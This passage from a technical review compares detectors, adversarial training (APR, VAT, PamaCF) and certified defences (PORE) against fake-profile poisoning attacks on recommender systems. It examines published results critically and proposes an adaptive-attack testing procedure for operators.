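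Some of the gain on Gowalla may come from comparison with a weak baseline. The undefended model had an NDCG@20 of 7.16% on clean data and 8.19% under the Rev attack. There is no obvious reason for fake profiles to improve the ranking for genuine users by 14%, so the undefended model could probably have done better on the clean data. To measure what adversarial training adds, an operator should first tune the undefended model as thoroughly as the defended one, including its learning rate and its penalty on long embeddings.

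## Comparing the two defences on the same attacks

In their experiments on VAT, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors and adversarial training on the same fake profiles. They used three data sets (Gowalla check-ins, Yelp2018 business data and MIND news clicks), two base models (matrix factorisation and LightGCN) and four attacks (random, bandwagon, DP and Rev). The attacker always had a budget of 1% and promoted five unpopular items that appeared in nobody's top 50 without an attack. Rev did not run on MIND, which leaves 22 combinations of data, base model and attack.

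The researchers ran only one detector, GraphRfi, on all 22. The other, LLM4Dec, comes from the LoRec study and uses a language model. It needs item descriptions, so they ran it only on MIND. They trained both detectors on simulated fake profiles from the random attack. The adversarial training methods were APR and VAT, plus SharpCF for matrix factorisation on Gowalla and Yelp2018.

The next table gives T-HR@50 in per cent for five of the combinations.

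| Data, base model and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018, LightGCN, Rev | 1.761 | 1.597 | 1.139 | 0.927 |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN, DP | 0.451 | 0.581 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation, DP | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation, random | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.201 | 0.121 |
| MIND, matrix factorisation, random | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

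Yelp2018 has 31,668 users, so in the first row each target item reached about 558 people with no defence. GraphRfi reduced this to about 506, APR to 361 and VAT to 294. Even with VAT, each target item reached nearly as many people as the attacker had fake profiles (about 317). In the third row, each item reached about 60 people with no defence, 52 with GraphRfi, 10 with APR and 8 with VAT.

T-HR@50 is zero without an attack, so the percentage by which a defence lowers it is the share of the attack's effect that the defence prevents. Across the 22 combinations, the median share was 10% for GraphRfi, 20% for APR and 47% for VAT. APR did better than GraphRfi in 15. On average, GraphRfi made the attack more successful in seven combinations and APR did so in four, although some of these increases were tiny. VAT made the attack less successful in all 22.

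### Where the detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detectors defend well against attacks like those in their training data, and that GraphRfi is much weaker against other attacks. Their figures support the second conclusion, but they don't show that GraphRfi defends well against attacks like those in its training data. GraphRfi prevented 58% of the random attack's effect with LightGCN on Gowalla, but at most 20% in the other five tests of that attack. In two of those five, the attack was more effective than with no defence.

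GraphRfi's clearest failure was against DP with LightGCN on Yelp2018, where T-HR@50 rose from 0.451% to 0.581%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.040 and 0.049, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gowalla's check-in data may have put GraphRfi at a disadvantage. Several of its detector's behavioural features come from star ratings and votes on reviews, which check-ins don't have.

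LLM4Dec did better than GraphRfi. On MIND with matrix factorisation, it cut the random attack's T-HR@50 from 0.032% to 0.020%, the lowest figure for any defence in that test. It also halved the number of people the bandwagon attack reached per target item, from about 240 to 118, although it had not been trained on bandwagon fakes. VAT cut that number to about 45. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on PamaCF, LLM4Dec needed a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while most of the other defences ran on a single 24 GB card in several hours per experiment.

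The comparison also included StDenoise, a general data-cleaning method that removes individual interactions that fit the user's embedding poorly. It doesn't try to identify fake accounts. It worked very well against the random attack with LightGCN on Yelp2018, but in the same setting it raised the success of the Rev attack from 1.761% to 5.965%, or from about 558 people per target item to 1,889. This may be because computed profiles fit the model well, so the cleaning removed more genuine interactions than fake ones. An operator who already cleans training data this way should check that it doesn't help attackers.

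### Where adversarial training failed

APR had its worst results with matrix factorisation on Gowalla. Average T-HR@50 rose by 0.053 percentage points under the random attack, from 0.120% to 0.184% under the bandwagon attack, and from 0.246% to 0.261% under Rev. These averages are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues state in the PamaCF paper that each figure is the mean of five runs and each error range is a standard deviation. For the random attack, the standard deviations were 0.030 without a defence and 0.091 with APR. The standard error of the increase is therefore about 0.043, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

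However, APR made the random attack on MIND more successful. It raised T-HR@50 from 0.032% to 0.083%, or from about 45 people per target item to 118. The standard deviations were 0.007 and 0.013, so the increase was nearly eight times its standard error. On the same data and base model, APR more than halved the success of the bandwagon attack, so an operator who tested only that attack would have missed the problem.

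The PamaCF paper adds a third base model, NeurMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. With this model on Gowalla, APR cut the random attack's success by 77% and GraphRfi cut it by 40%. But under the Rev attack, T-HR@50 rose from 0.210% with no defence to 0.426% with APR and 0.248% with GraphRfi.

These results are hard to reconcile with the statement by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training methods "consistently show stable defense". APR tends to reinforce the fake profiles' own preferences, which could explain some of the increases. SharpCF is another exception to that statement. On Gowalla it raised the success of all four attacks. Under DP, success rose from 0.201% to 0.303%, well outside the variation between runs. On Yelp2018 it changed each attack's success by no more than 3%.

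VAT's results are much better, but some of its advantage over APR is within the noise. Against DP with matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the published table lists VAT's 0.028% as a 17% gain over APR's 0.034%. APR's standard deviation in that test was 0.021, so five runs are too few to distinguish the two. Against Rev with LightGCN on Yelp2018, the gap between 1.139% and 0.927% is about twice its standard error, which is stronger but not conclusive evidence.

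### Ordinary accuracy

Without an attack, GraphRfi lowered the HR@20 of matrix factorisation on Gowalla from 11.35% to 10.43%, whereas APR raised it to 13.06%. (The PamaCF paper lists the same figures as Recall@20.) Over the whole data set, APR gives about 5,400 more correct recommendations than GraphRfi, or roughly one more for every five or six users.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in recommendation accuracy with detectors to mistakes about which users are genuine. On clean data, every account counts as genuine, so the only mistake a detector can make is to give a genuine user less weight. Yet the drop with GraphRfi was much smaller on other datasets. HR@20 fell from 3.76% to 3.73% on Yelp2018 and stayed at 1.20% on MIND, where LLM4Dec also left it unchanged.

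Even on Gowalla, the evidence of a loss is mixed. GraphRfi found fewer correct items but ranked them higher, so NDCG@20 rose from 7.16% to 7.97%. Under the Rev attack, HR@20 was 10.70% for the undefended model and 10.50% for GraphRfi, a relative loss of 2% instead of 8%. This is another sign that the undefended baseline was weak on the clean Gowalla data, which may distort the loss attributed to the detector as well as APR's gain.

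### Fairness of the comparison

The researchers who ran the comparison also designed VAT, so they had an interest in its success, and no one has independently repeated the full test. Their PamaCF paper doesn't count as a repetition, because its figures for the defences included in both papers are almost the same. The papers disagree on StDenoise against the random attack with matrix factorisation on Yelp2018, where the VAT paper gives 0.015% and the PamaCF paper gives 0.108%. Both give a standard deviation of 0.038, so one of the averages is probably a misprint.

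The detectors in the VAT comparison were trained on one simulated attack, but an operator could simulate several, as Li and colleagues did for SemanticShield. A detector trained on bandwagon and optimised fakes might have done better here. However, the detectors also had an advantage, because simulated fakes are all labelled correctly. Lai and Zhou had already found that GraphRfi fails when some fakes are labelled "genuine", and the VAT comparison did not test this.

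GraphRfi dates from 2020 and was a weak representative of detection methods by 2024. The comparison left out PDR, which Lai and Zhou had published to fix GraphRfi's faults, and CBS, which needs only interaction data and later did well in Li and colleagues' tests. The researchers also tried ten perturbation sizes for APR and VAT, but implemented GraphRfi as its original paper describes. The results are therefore better evidence about GraphRfi than about detection in general.

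The comparison is also difficult because the attacks achieved little even without a defence. When an attack reaches only 60 of 29,858 people, any improvement is hard to measure, and a difference of a few users can change the ranking of the defences. Attacks on other systems have been far more successful. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) reports experiments on MovieLens-1M, a film data set, using a matrix factorisation model that predicts ratings. With a 3% budget and 40% of the genuine data, the average attack put unpopular target items in about 95% of users' top 50. Each target item had fewer than five genuine ratings, so the fake profiles' top ratings probably dominated the model's estimate of it for every user. A defence that prevented 47% of that effect would still leave the item in about half of all users' lists.

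T-HR@50 also measures something different from detection accuracy. In its designers' own tests on Yelp reviews, GraphRfi found 99% of labelled fraudsters, but in the first row of the table it prevented only 9% of the Rev attack's effect. The data, labels and base models differed, so these figures don't contradict each other. T-HR@50 doesn't show why GraphRfi did badly. It may have missed the fakes, or it may have reduced their weight while their links in the graph continued to influence the recommendations. A test that also reported recall and the false-positive rate would distinguish these explanations.

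### An independent test on film data

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which comes from outside the group that designed VAT and PamaCF, compares a principal component detector, which removes the accounts it flags, with two robust training methods, PamaCF and Adversarial Poisoning Training. The comparison uses MovieLens-1M ratings with 1% fake profiles and two base models, LightGCN and a matrix factorisation model trained with BPR.

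The paper mainly presents SharpAP, a new method for computing fake profiles. Existing optimised attacks compute profiles against one substitute recommender, so the profiles may work less well on the real one. SharpAP computes them against the worst nearby version of the substitute, much as adversarial training prepares a model for the worst nearby perturbation. The researchers tested three existing attacks with and without SharpAP, for a total of six attacks on each base model.

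In one set of tests, the attacker tried to promote popular films to women but not to men. The researchers measured success by subtracting the men's hit ratio for the target items from the women's. With LightGCN, this difference was 3.51 percentage points before any attack, because the films were already more often in women's top 10. One attack, RAPU, raised it to 5.11 points, an increase of 1.60. The principal component detector brought it down to 4.16, which prevented 0.95 of the 1.60 points, or 59%. The same calculation for all 12 tests gives these shares:

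| Defence | Average share prevented | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component detector | 31% | 8% | 59% |
| Adversarial Poisoning Training | 37% | 12% | 61% |
| PamaCF | 51% | 36% | 76% |

PamaCF, a robust training method, did best in all 12 tests. But the detector beat another robust training method, Adversarial Poisoning Training, in three of them, so robust training wasn't always better than detection.

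In the other set of tests, the attacker promoted the target items to all users. The detector reduced the target hit ratio by 5% on average, Adversarial Poisoning Training by 8% and PamaCF by 13%. These reductions look smaller partly because the hit ratio includes users whom the target items reached even without an attack. The percentages therefore probably understate how much of the attack's effect each defence prevented.

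This result is useful support for PamaCF because it comes from independent researchers, on data that PamaCF's designers had not used. But a detector based on principal components is an even weaker point of comparison than GraphRfi. The same kind of detector found none of the fakes from four newer attacks in Li and colleagues' MovieLens tests, and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* offers a possible reason. In its plot of LightGCN embeddings, the fakes from an ordinary optimised attack formed tight clusters, while those computed with SharpAP were scattered among genuine users.

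This test did not include VAT, CBS, PDR or SemanticShield. None of these studies compares a strong recent detector with VAT or PamaCF on the same attacks, so it is unclear whether the best detectors work better than the best robust training methods.

### Benchmark libraries

Shared software could make the two defences easier to compare, since researchers often prepare data and set up attacks differently. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a library that runs an attack, a defence and a recommender in sequence. Each defence must return a data set with the fakes removed. This suits detectors, but adversarial training does not fit naturally because it returns a differently trained model. The published tests accordingly compare six detectors and include no robust training method.

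BayesDetector, a supervised method, had about 90% recall and precision for fakes under all five attacks. PCASelectUser, which is based on principal components, found no more than 6% of the fakes under any of them. But the published precision and recall imply that about 39% of accounts were fake in BayesDetector's test and about 5% in PCASelectUser's. If only 1% of accounts were fake, BayesDetector's precision would be about 14% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

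Each of the three supervised detectors also performed almost identically against five very different attacks. DegreeSAD's recall, for example, was between 62.7% and 63.2% for all five. Since 39% is far more than a normal attack budget, many of the fakes in these tests may have come from a shared labelled set instead of the attack under test. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well each detector handles a particular attack.

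A comparison should include the recommendations themselves, as one result from the library shows. Before detection, the Legup attack put its target items in users' top 10 on MovieLens more often than any other attack did. After Wang and colleagues applied PCASelectUser, Legup was the least successful attack, although the detector caught only 6% of its fake profiles. Removing so few fakes is unlikely to explain such a change. PCASelectUser also removed genuine accounts, which can change the recommendations too, and a new training run can produce different lists from similar data. An operator should therefore repeat the test over several training runs, and also with the same number of accounts removed at random.

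Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) present a second library, ShillingREC, in *Towards Robust Recommendation*. They used it to evaluate basic attacks and recommendation models, but not to compare defences. Neither library's published results therefore compare detectors with adversarial training.

### Studies that compare only one kind of defence

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* tests one of the two defences, adversarial training, against a new method called Triple Cooperative Defense, which trains three recommenders together. When two of them predict the same rating for an empty cell, that prediction becomes training data for the third. On average, this method prevented more than 88% of the attacks' effect on randomly chosen target items and more than 82% on unpopular ones. Adversarial training reduced the change in the target items' rank only slightly.

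Adversarial training did much worse here than in the VAT paper, and the settings may explain part of the difference. Larger perturbations improved robustness but made predictions worse, so the researchers limited the perturbation to 0.03, far below the 0.5 that He and colleagues recommend for APR. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because one model predicts ratings and the other ranks items, but a low limit could have kept adversarial training from helping much. The earlier version of this work, *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022), also cites a study in which perturbing model parameters gave poor protection against poisoning.

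Results for GraphRfi also vary. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) compares it with two general denoising methods, BOD and DCF, and a new defence called SIM, using base models that learn partly by comparing altered versions of the interaction graph. GraphRfi was second only to SIM at keeping target items out of users' lists, a much stronger result than in most of the VAT tests. However, it had the lowest recommendation accuracy of the four defences, while BOD and DCF kept accuracy high but stopped less of the attack. The VAT results suggest the reverse for GraphRfi on Yelp2018, where it lost almost no accuracy but gave little protection.

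## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

Most published tests of a defence use fake profiles designed for an undefended recommender. An attacker who knows about the defence can design different profiles, and these may work where the others failed.

### Why an attack on an undefended model proves little

Let $S(F,d)$ be the target hit ratio when a set of fake profiles $F$ enters the training data of a service with defence $d$. An attacker who expects no defence chooses the profiles $F_0$ that make $S(F,\text{none})$ as high as possible. The usual test adds the same profiles to the defended service and measures $S(F_0,d)$. An operator would rather know the highest ratio that any attack within the budget $b$ could reach, and

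$$S(F_0,d)\;\le\;\max_{|F|\le b} S(F,d)$$

The usual test therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, but showing that the service is safe requires an upper limit. A low $S(F_0,d)$ may mean that the defence is strong, or only that $F_0$ was a poor choice against it.

RDMA, the rating-deviation feature described earlier, exposes short fake profiles but can give long ones the same score as a genuine user. A detector based on it could therefore achieve perfect recall in a test that used only short profiles, even though long profiles would defeat it.

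Results for adversarial training are open to the same doubt. APR cut the DP attack's T-HR@50 on Gowalla from 0.201% to 0.034%. But DP computes its profiles to suit a particular model, so almost any change to the training might have weakened them. To measure how much of the reduction has this cause, a tester can add the same profiles to the training data of an undefended model that differs from the original in some harmless way, such as embedding length, and see how much of the attack's effect disappears.

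### A test procedure

An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the finished defence:

1. State what the attacker knows. List the recommender's algorithm, its training data, the method of defence and its settings separately, along with any feedback the attacker receives, such as the recommendations shown to the fake accounts.
2. Fix the complete defence, including the detector's threshold, what the service does with flagged accounts, and how it trains the recommender afterwards.
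3. Design the attack against that whole system, and judge it by the target hit ratio after the defence has acted.
4. Repeat the test with several attack budgets and profile lengths.
5. Repeat each combination with new training runs and different target items.
6. Report the target hit ratio, the detector's recall and false-positive rate, and the ordinary hit ratio together, with and without the attack.

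At least one of the simulated attackers should know everything about the defence. If the defence works against this attacker, the operator doesn't need to keep it secret. If it fails, repeating the test with an attacker who knows the method but not its settings shows how much protection comes from keeping the settings secret.

The third step matters because escaping a detector and promoting an item are different goals. A fake profile that copied a genuine user's history would be very hard to detect, but it would not promote anything new. Profiles that promote an item strongly are no use to the attacker if the service removes them all. Testing only a detector can therefore exaggerate or understate the threat, as can testing only robust training when the service also filters accounts.

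The tests should cover attack budgets from well below 1% to several per cent, because small attacks give a detector less evidence and large ones can do damage even when it catches most of the fake profiles.

Researchers have to report the three kinds of result together because each can mislead without the others. Suppose a detector with a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 15% lowers the target hit ratio from 2% to 0.5%. It missed most of the fakes despite the large drop, and it may have lowered the ratio by removing genuine users whose histories linked the fakes to everyone else. The ordinary hit ratio would show how much these removals worsened recommendations for the remaining users.

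An adaptive test also gives only a lower limit on the harm an attacker can do, because a better attack may exist. Some checks reveal a test that is too weak. The adapted attack should do at least as well as the original, since the attacker could have kept the old profiles. It should also do at least as well as the random and bandwagon attacks, which anyone can run. Its success should grow with the number of fake accounts. If it still fails when half of all accounts are fake, the attack probably has a fault.

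### Evidence on detectors

The study that introduced DP tested whether the attack's fake profiles could get past a detector, using film ratings from 943 people. The detector combined RDMA and similar features with a search for items that suspicious accounts had rated highly. For each attack, the researchers trained the detector on fakes produced by that attack, so it had examples of DP's profiles. They did not redesign DP to avoid the detector.

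With a budget of 5%, the detector missed 0.2% of the random attack's fakes, and the target items ended up in slightly fewer top 10 lists than before the attack. It missed 23% of DP's fakes and flagged 13% of genuine users. DP raised the target items' hit ratio from 0.0025 to 0.0151 with no detector and to 0.0067 with one, about 2.7 times its starting value. The detector prevented two-thirds of the increase. In a data set this small, the remaining increase puts each target item in about four more people's top 10 lists.

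The budget affected detection as well as damage. At a budget of 0.5%, the detector missed 38% of DP's fakes, partly because so few fakes sometimes left the target item with fewer top ratings than the search required. Testing only at 5% would have overstated how well the detector worked against small attacks.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report a much larger detection failure in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. Their attack, AGAS, uses language-model agents to coordinate a group of fake accounts and change the group's behaviour during the campaign. They tested five detectors on five data sets. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was between 0.29 and 0.35 for AGAS and between 0.67 and 0.93 for three earlier attacks.

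These figures need checking, because the published accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test accounts were fake. A detector's errors consist of missed fakes and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of fakes, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision, then

$$1-\text{accuracy} = \pi(1-R) + \pi R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

$$\pi = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-2R+R/P}$$

Against the AGAS attack on the smaller MovieLens data set, a detector called BaseDetect had an accuracy of 0.385, a precision of 0.360 and a recall of 0.345. The formula gives the share of fake profiles as 0.615/1.268, or 48%. The next table shows the results for all four attacks with the same detector and data. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

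| Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of test accounts that were fake | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonRec | 94.2% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 35% | 5% |
| AgentSA | 93.2% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 34% | 5% |
| AgentAttack | 91.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 36% | 7% |
| AGAS | 38.5% | 36.0% | 34.5% | 48% | 58% |

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how they put together the test accounts, so the difference is unexplained. They report that all attacks had the same budget of fake users for a given data set and recommender, which should have made the shares equal. Rounding is far too small to explain the gap. If the published figures are averages over several runs, which the researchers don't specify, the formula holds only approximately. In any case, fake users make up a third to a half of the test set, far more than the budgets of 0.5% to 3% in their other experiments.

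The false-positive rate is even harder to explain. BaseDetect flagged 5% to 7% of genuine accounts under the earlier attacks and 58% under AGAS. Fakes can change how genuine accounts look to a detector, for example by shifting items' average ratings, but this would be a very large effect. BaseDetect also flagged genuine accounts more often than fake ones. Reversing all its classifications would have raised its accuracy to 61.5%, and doing the same for every detector and data set in the AGAS results would give at least 60%. Detectors that could not tell the two groups apart would not be wrong so consistently. A reversed score or an unsuitable threshold could produce this pattern.

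AGAS may well be harder to detect than earlier attacks, but these results are not reliable enough to show by how much. Nguyen and colleagues also measured promotion without a detector. On the smaller MovieLens data set with matrix factorisation, AGAS put an unpopular target item in 4.0% of test users' top 10, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack. These figures don't show how many users the item would have reached after a detector had removed the accounts it flagged. If BaseDetect had removed 58% of genuine users, the recommender would have changed greatly.

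Neither experiment meets all the conditions of an adaptive test. DP was not adapted to the detector, and AGAS responds to signs of suppression on the platform but was not designed to defeat a particular detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector might do better than either attack.

### VAT against an adapted attack

Zhang and colleagues included one adaptive test in their VAT study. They adapted the DP attack and ran it against matrix factorisation on Gowalla, with these results for T-HR@50:

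| Defence | Original DP | Adapted DP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201% | not applicable |
| Best other defence | 0.034% | 0.049% |
| VAT | 0.028% | 0.033% |

Apart from VAT, the best defence against the original attack was APR, and the recommendation accuracy reported for the adaptive test suggests that it was also APR in that test. If so, adaptation increased the attack's success by 44% against APR and 18% against VAT. VAT still prevented 84% of the effect that DP had with no defence, down from 86% before adaptation. Each target item reached about 60 people with no defence, 15 with APR and 10 with VAT.

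VAT's lead over the best other defence grew from 17% under non-adaptive DP attacks to 33% under adaptive ones, but its own T-HR@50 got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues' statement that VAT "performs better in adaptive DP Attacks compared to non-adaptive ones" is therefore true only of its lead.

Even the larger lead is uncertain. The standard deviation of the best other defence's result was 0.024 percentage points, and VAT's was 0.004. The VAT paper doesn't give the number of runs. If it was five, as in the PamaCF experiments, the gap between the two defences is about 1.5 times its standard error. The number of runs needed to make a difference $\Delta$ twice its standard error is

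$$n = \frac{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. For the increase from 0.034% to 0.049% against APR, the standard deviations were 0.021 and 0.024 and $\Delta$ was 0.015, so about 18 runs would be needed.

The larger problem is that the adapted attack was weak. In the main VAT experiments on the same data and base model, the ordinary random attack reached 0.121% against VAT, the bandwagon attack 0.101% and Rev 0.103%. The adapted DP attack reached only 0.033%. An attacker who knew the service used VAT would do better to run the random attack, which needs no optimisation and would reach about 36 people per target item instead of 10. The adapted attack therefore fails one of the simple checks above, and we can infer little from 0.033% about the worst an attacker could do.

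The adaptive test also used a setting that favoured VAT. VAT had prevented 86% of the original DP attack's effect with matrix factorisation on Gowalla, but only 19% with LightGCN on Yelp2018. An adaptive test in the second setting would have been more useful to an operator. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted DP, so readers can't judge whether the attack took full account of VAT's perturbations.

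The researchers did not adapt Rev, which they say "cannot be adaptive" because it depends closely on the loss function. This may explain why their version of Rev was hard to adapt, but it does not show that VAT would withstand an attacker who found a way. The missing result is important because Rev was the most successful attack in three of the four undefended tests on Gowalla and Yelp2018.

VAT is meant to give the most protection to users the model fits closely, meaning those with low training losses, so an attack adapted to it might mainly affect users with high losses. A stronger test should therefore measure the target hit ratio separately for each group, because an average over all users could hide a shift in the attack's effect from one group to the other.

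### Attacks with very small budgets

VAT's main tests all used a budget of 1%. On a service with a million users, that means 10,000 fake accounts, which might be hard to create and easy to notice. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied budgets of 0.1% and 0.05%, or 1,000 and 500 accounts on a service of that size. Its attack promotes the target item through its association with another item that the intended users are more likely to want. The attack assumes that the attacker has part of the service's data, or data from a closely related service, but does not know how the recommender works.

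On Amazon book data with a matrix factorisation recommender, IndirectAD put the target item in the top 20 for 1.14% of users with a budget of 0.1%, while the closest comparable attack reached no users. With a budget of 0.05%, IndirectAD reached 0.38% of users. These results may depend on very few people, since 6 and 2 users out of 525 would give exactly these percentages. They still show that an attack can have some effect at a twentieth of the usual budget.

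Mao and colleagues point out that even with a low budget, the attack's regular pairing of items can leave a detectable trace. They tested simple statistical detectors and a less regular version of the attack. They state that they did not test it against all the safeguards a platform might use, such as limits on registration, bot detection and methods that look for fraud in the links between accounts.

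Zhang and colleagues' results at a 1% attack budget do not show how well robust training with VAT would resist IndirectAD at 0.05%. A smaller attack should move the embeddings less and so be easier to resist, but it might need less movement if it moves them in a more effective direction. To find out, an operator would have to run IndirectAD against a recommender trained with VAT at the same low budgets, with enough runs to measure effects on a handful of users.

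### "Not broken" and "not tested"

A defence can have a good record because attackers tried to defeat it and failed, or because nobody tried. The published evidence for several defences looks like this:

| Defence | Attack designed against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRfi | MetaC | Failed when some fakes carried the label "genuine" |
| VAT | Adapted DP, on one data set and base model | Little change, but the attack was weaker than the random attack |
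| PDR | None reported by its designers | Unknown |
| SemanticShield | None among the attacks in its designers' tests | Unknown |

Of the four defences, only GraphRfi has clearly failed against an attack designed to defeat it. This does not show that it is the weakest, because the others have faced easier tests. SemanticShield, for example, did well against two attacks that were not in its training data, but neither was designed to get past its language model.

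If a defence's performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown, an operator comparing defences should test it. A statement such as "reduced the target hit ratio to 0.1% against four attacks at a 1% budget, none of them adapted to the defence" is more useful than "robust to poisoning", because the reader can see which conditions remain untested.

### PORE and certified robustness

A defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against a stronger one. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind and size. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *PORE* as the first method to give such a proof for recommenders under poisoning attacks.

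PORE trains many small recommenders on random subsamples of users and combines their recommendations by voting:

1. Choose $s$ of the service's users at random.
2. Train a recommender on those users' ratings alone, with any algorithm.
3. Let it recommend one item to each user in the subsample.
4. Repeat these steps many times. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 small recommenders in their main experiments.
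5. Count the votes for each item, and show each user the $N$ items with the most votes.

A fake profile can influence only the small recommenders whose subsamples contain it. Suppose there are $n$ genuine users and $e$ fakes. For any genuine user, the share of votes that come from subsamples without a fake is

$$a_e = \prod_{k=1}^{e}\left(1-\frac{s-1}{n-1+k}\right)$$

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls all the other votes. An item that had a share $v$ of the votes before the attack then keeps at least $a_e v$ and can have at most $a_e v + (1-a_e)$, reaching the maximum if the attacker gives it every contaminated vote. If one item's minimum is above a competitor's maximum, no choice of fake ratings can reverse their order.

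In a small example, there are 100 genuine users and each subsample has 10. One fake leaves $1-9/100$, or 91%, of a user's votes untouched. Two fakes leave 83%. The user sees two recommendations, and items A and B are ones that this person really likes:

| Item | Votes without fakes | With one fake | With two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | at least 36.4% | at least 33.2% |
| B | 32% | at least 29.1% | at least 26.5% |
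| C | 18% | at most 25.4% | at most 32.0% |
| D | 10% | at most 18.1% | at most 25.4% |

With one fake profile, neither C nor D can overtake A or B, so both recommendations are safe. With two, C could overtake B, but A is still certain to keep its place. The number of recommendations guaranteed to survive, whatever ratings the attacker chooses, falls from two to one.

PORE combines such comparisons to guarantee, for each user, that at least $r$ of the $N$ recommended items will belong to a chosen set, such as the user's held-out items, if there are at most $e$ fakes. The proof also uses the fact that each small recommender has only one vote per user, so an attacker who wants to raise several items has to divide the contaminated votes among them. Jia and colleagues found that this gave much stronger guarantees than directly adapting an earlier proof for classifiers, which considers each item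 separately.

They report the results as certified Precision@$N$, the average over genuine users of $r$ divided by $N$. For example, if a system has a certified Precision@10 of 0.3 with five fakes, no attack with up to five fakes can push its average precision below 0.3. Users will still get an average of at least three correct recommendations out of ten, though one user might have six guaranteed items and another none. Precision under a real attack could be much higher. PORE estimates the vote shares from a sample of all possible subsamples, so the guarantee could be wrong, but in the main experiments the chance that it was wrong for even one user was at most 0.1%.

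### What PORE's guarantee leaves open

PORE's guarantee covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work. Even if nine of every user's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the target item could take the remaining place in everyone's top 10, for a T-HR@10 of 100%. The guarantee excludes a target item only if all ten of the user's original recommendations are guaranteed to stay and the item was not among them. A useful certificate against promotion would limit the number of genuine users who see the target item.

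The number of fakes PORE can tolerate is also small. For a list of ten items, the theorem can guarantee nothing once fakes contaminate more than ten-elevenths of a user's votes, because the attacker could then give each of ten other items more votes than any original item is sure to keep. The next table gives the largest number of fakes at which any guarantee is possible, calculated from the paper's subsample sizes.

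| Data | Genuine users | Users per subsample | Largest number of fakes | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 200 | 10 | 1.1% |
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 300 | 6 | 0.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 500 | 27 | 0.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1,000 | 13 | 0.2% |

These limits are for an ideal user, and the practical limits are lower. With nine fakes and subsamples of 200 on MovieLens-100K, the user's favourite item would need about three-quarters of all the votes for even one recommendation to be safe. On MovieLens-1M, a 1% budget allows 60 fakes, far more than the limits in the table. Subsamples of 200 users would make some guarantee possible at that budget, but each small recommender would be trained on only 3% of the users.

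Despite the small subsamples, PORE hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack. With an algorithm that recommends items similar to those a user has rated, Precision@10 went from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens-100K and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens-1M. With BPR, it rose from 35.0% to 35.2% on MovieLens-100K and from 32.4% to 36.3% on MovieLens-1M. These tests used the larger subsamples in the table, so the figures apply to settings that tolerate at most 6 and 13 fakes.

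The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows all the data, the algorithm and its parameters, and whose fake profiles can rate every item. Jia and colleagues point out that profiles with so many ratings would be easy to detect, and that limiting the number of ratings per fake profile could support a stronger proof. The calculation also starts from a rating matrix with no fake profiles. An operator whose data may already contain some can still train PORE and use its recommendations, but cannot calculate the guarantee directly from that data.

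## Choosing and combining the defences

An operator can narrow the choice of defence by answering five questions:

1. Does the service have trustworthy labels, meaning accounts it has confirmed as fake or genuine?
2. What share of its accounts is likely to be fake?
3. What does it cost to flag a genuine user by mistake?
4. How soon can the operator retrain the recommender?
5. Is the main threat the promotion of one item, or worse recommendations for everyone?

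No published test compares defences on all five points, so the advice below draws on separate results.

### Labels and the share of fake accounts

A supervised detector suits an operator who has several hundred confirmed fake profiles. If the labels come from another detector and may be wrong, PDR is a better fit because it can revise them during training. An operator with no labels can use an unsupervised detector such as CBS, or adversarial training. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents language models as a way to overcome the dependence on labels and gives LoRec as an example, but LoRec trains on labelled fakes.

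Labels don't help if the detector's input hides the difference between fake and genuine accounts. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, trained detectors on labelled LightGCN embeddings from MovieLens-1M. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine account. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was at least 0.999 against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon profiles, but averaged 0.48 to 0.49 against fakes that copied a real user's history and added one to three target items. LightGCN's only input is which items each account has used, and the copies had used almost the same items as the originals.

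A simple check on the raw histories worked much better. It finds each account's highest Jaccard similarity with any other account. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two histories share divided by the number that appear in either. If a fake copies a 50-item history and adds two items, the similarity is 50/52, or 0.96. The check had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 in the four tests with copied profiles. Its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, so it is better suited to a first screen than to automatic removal.

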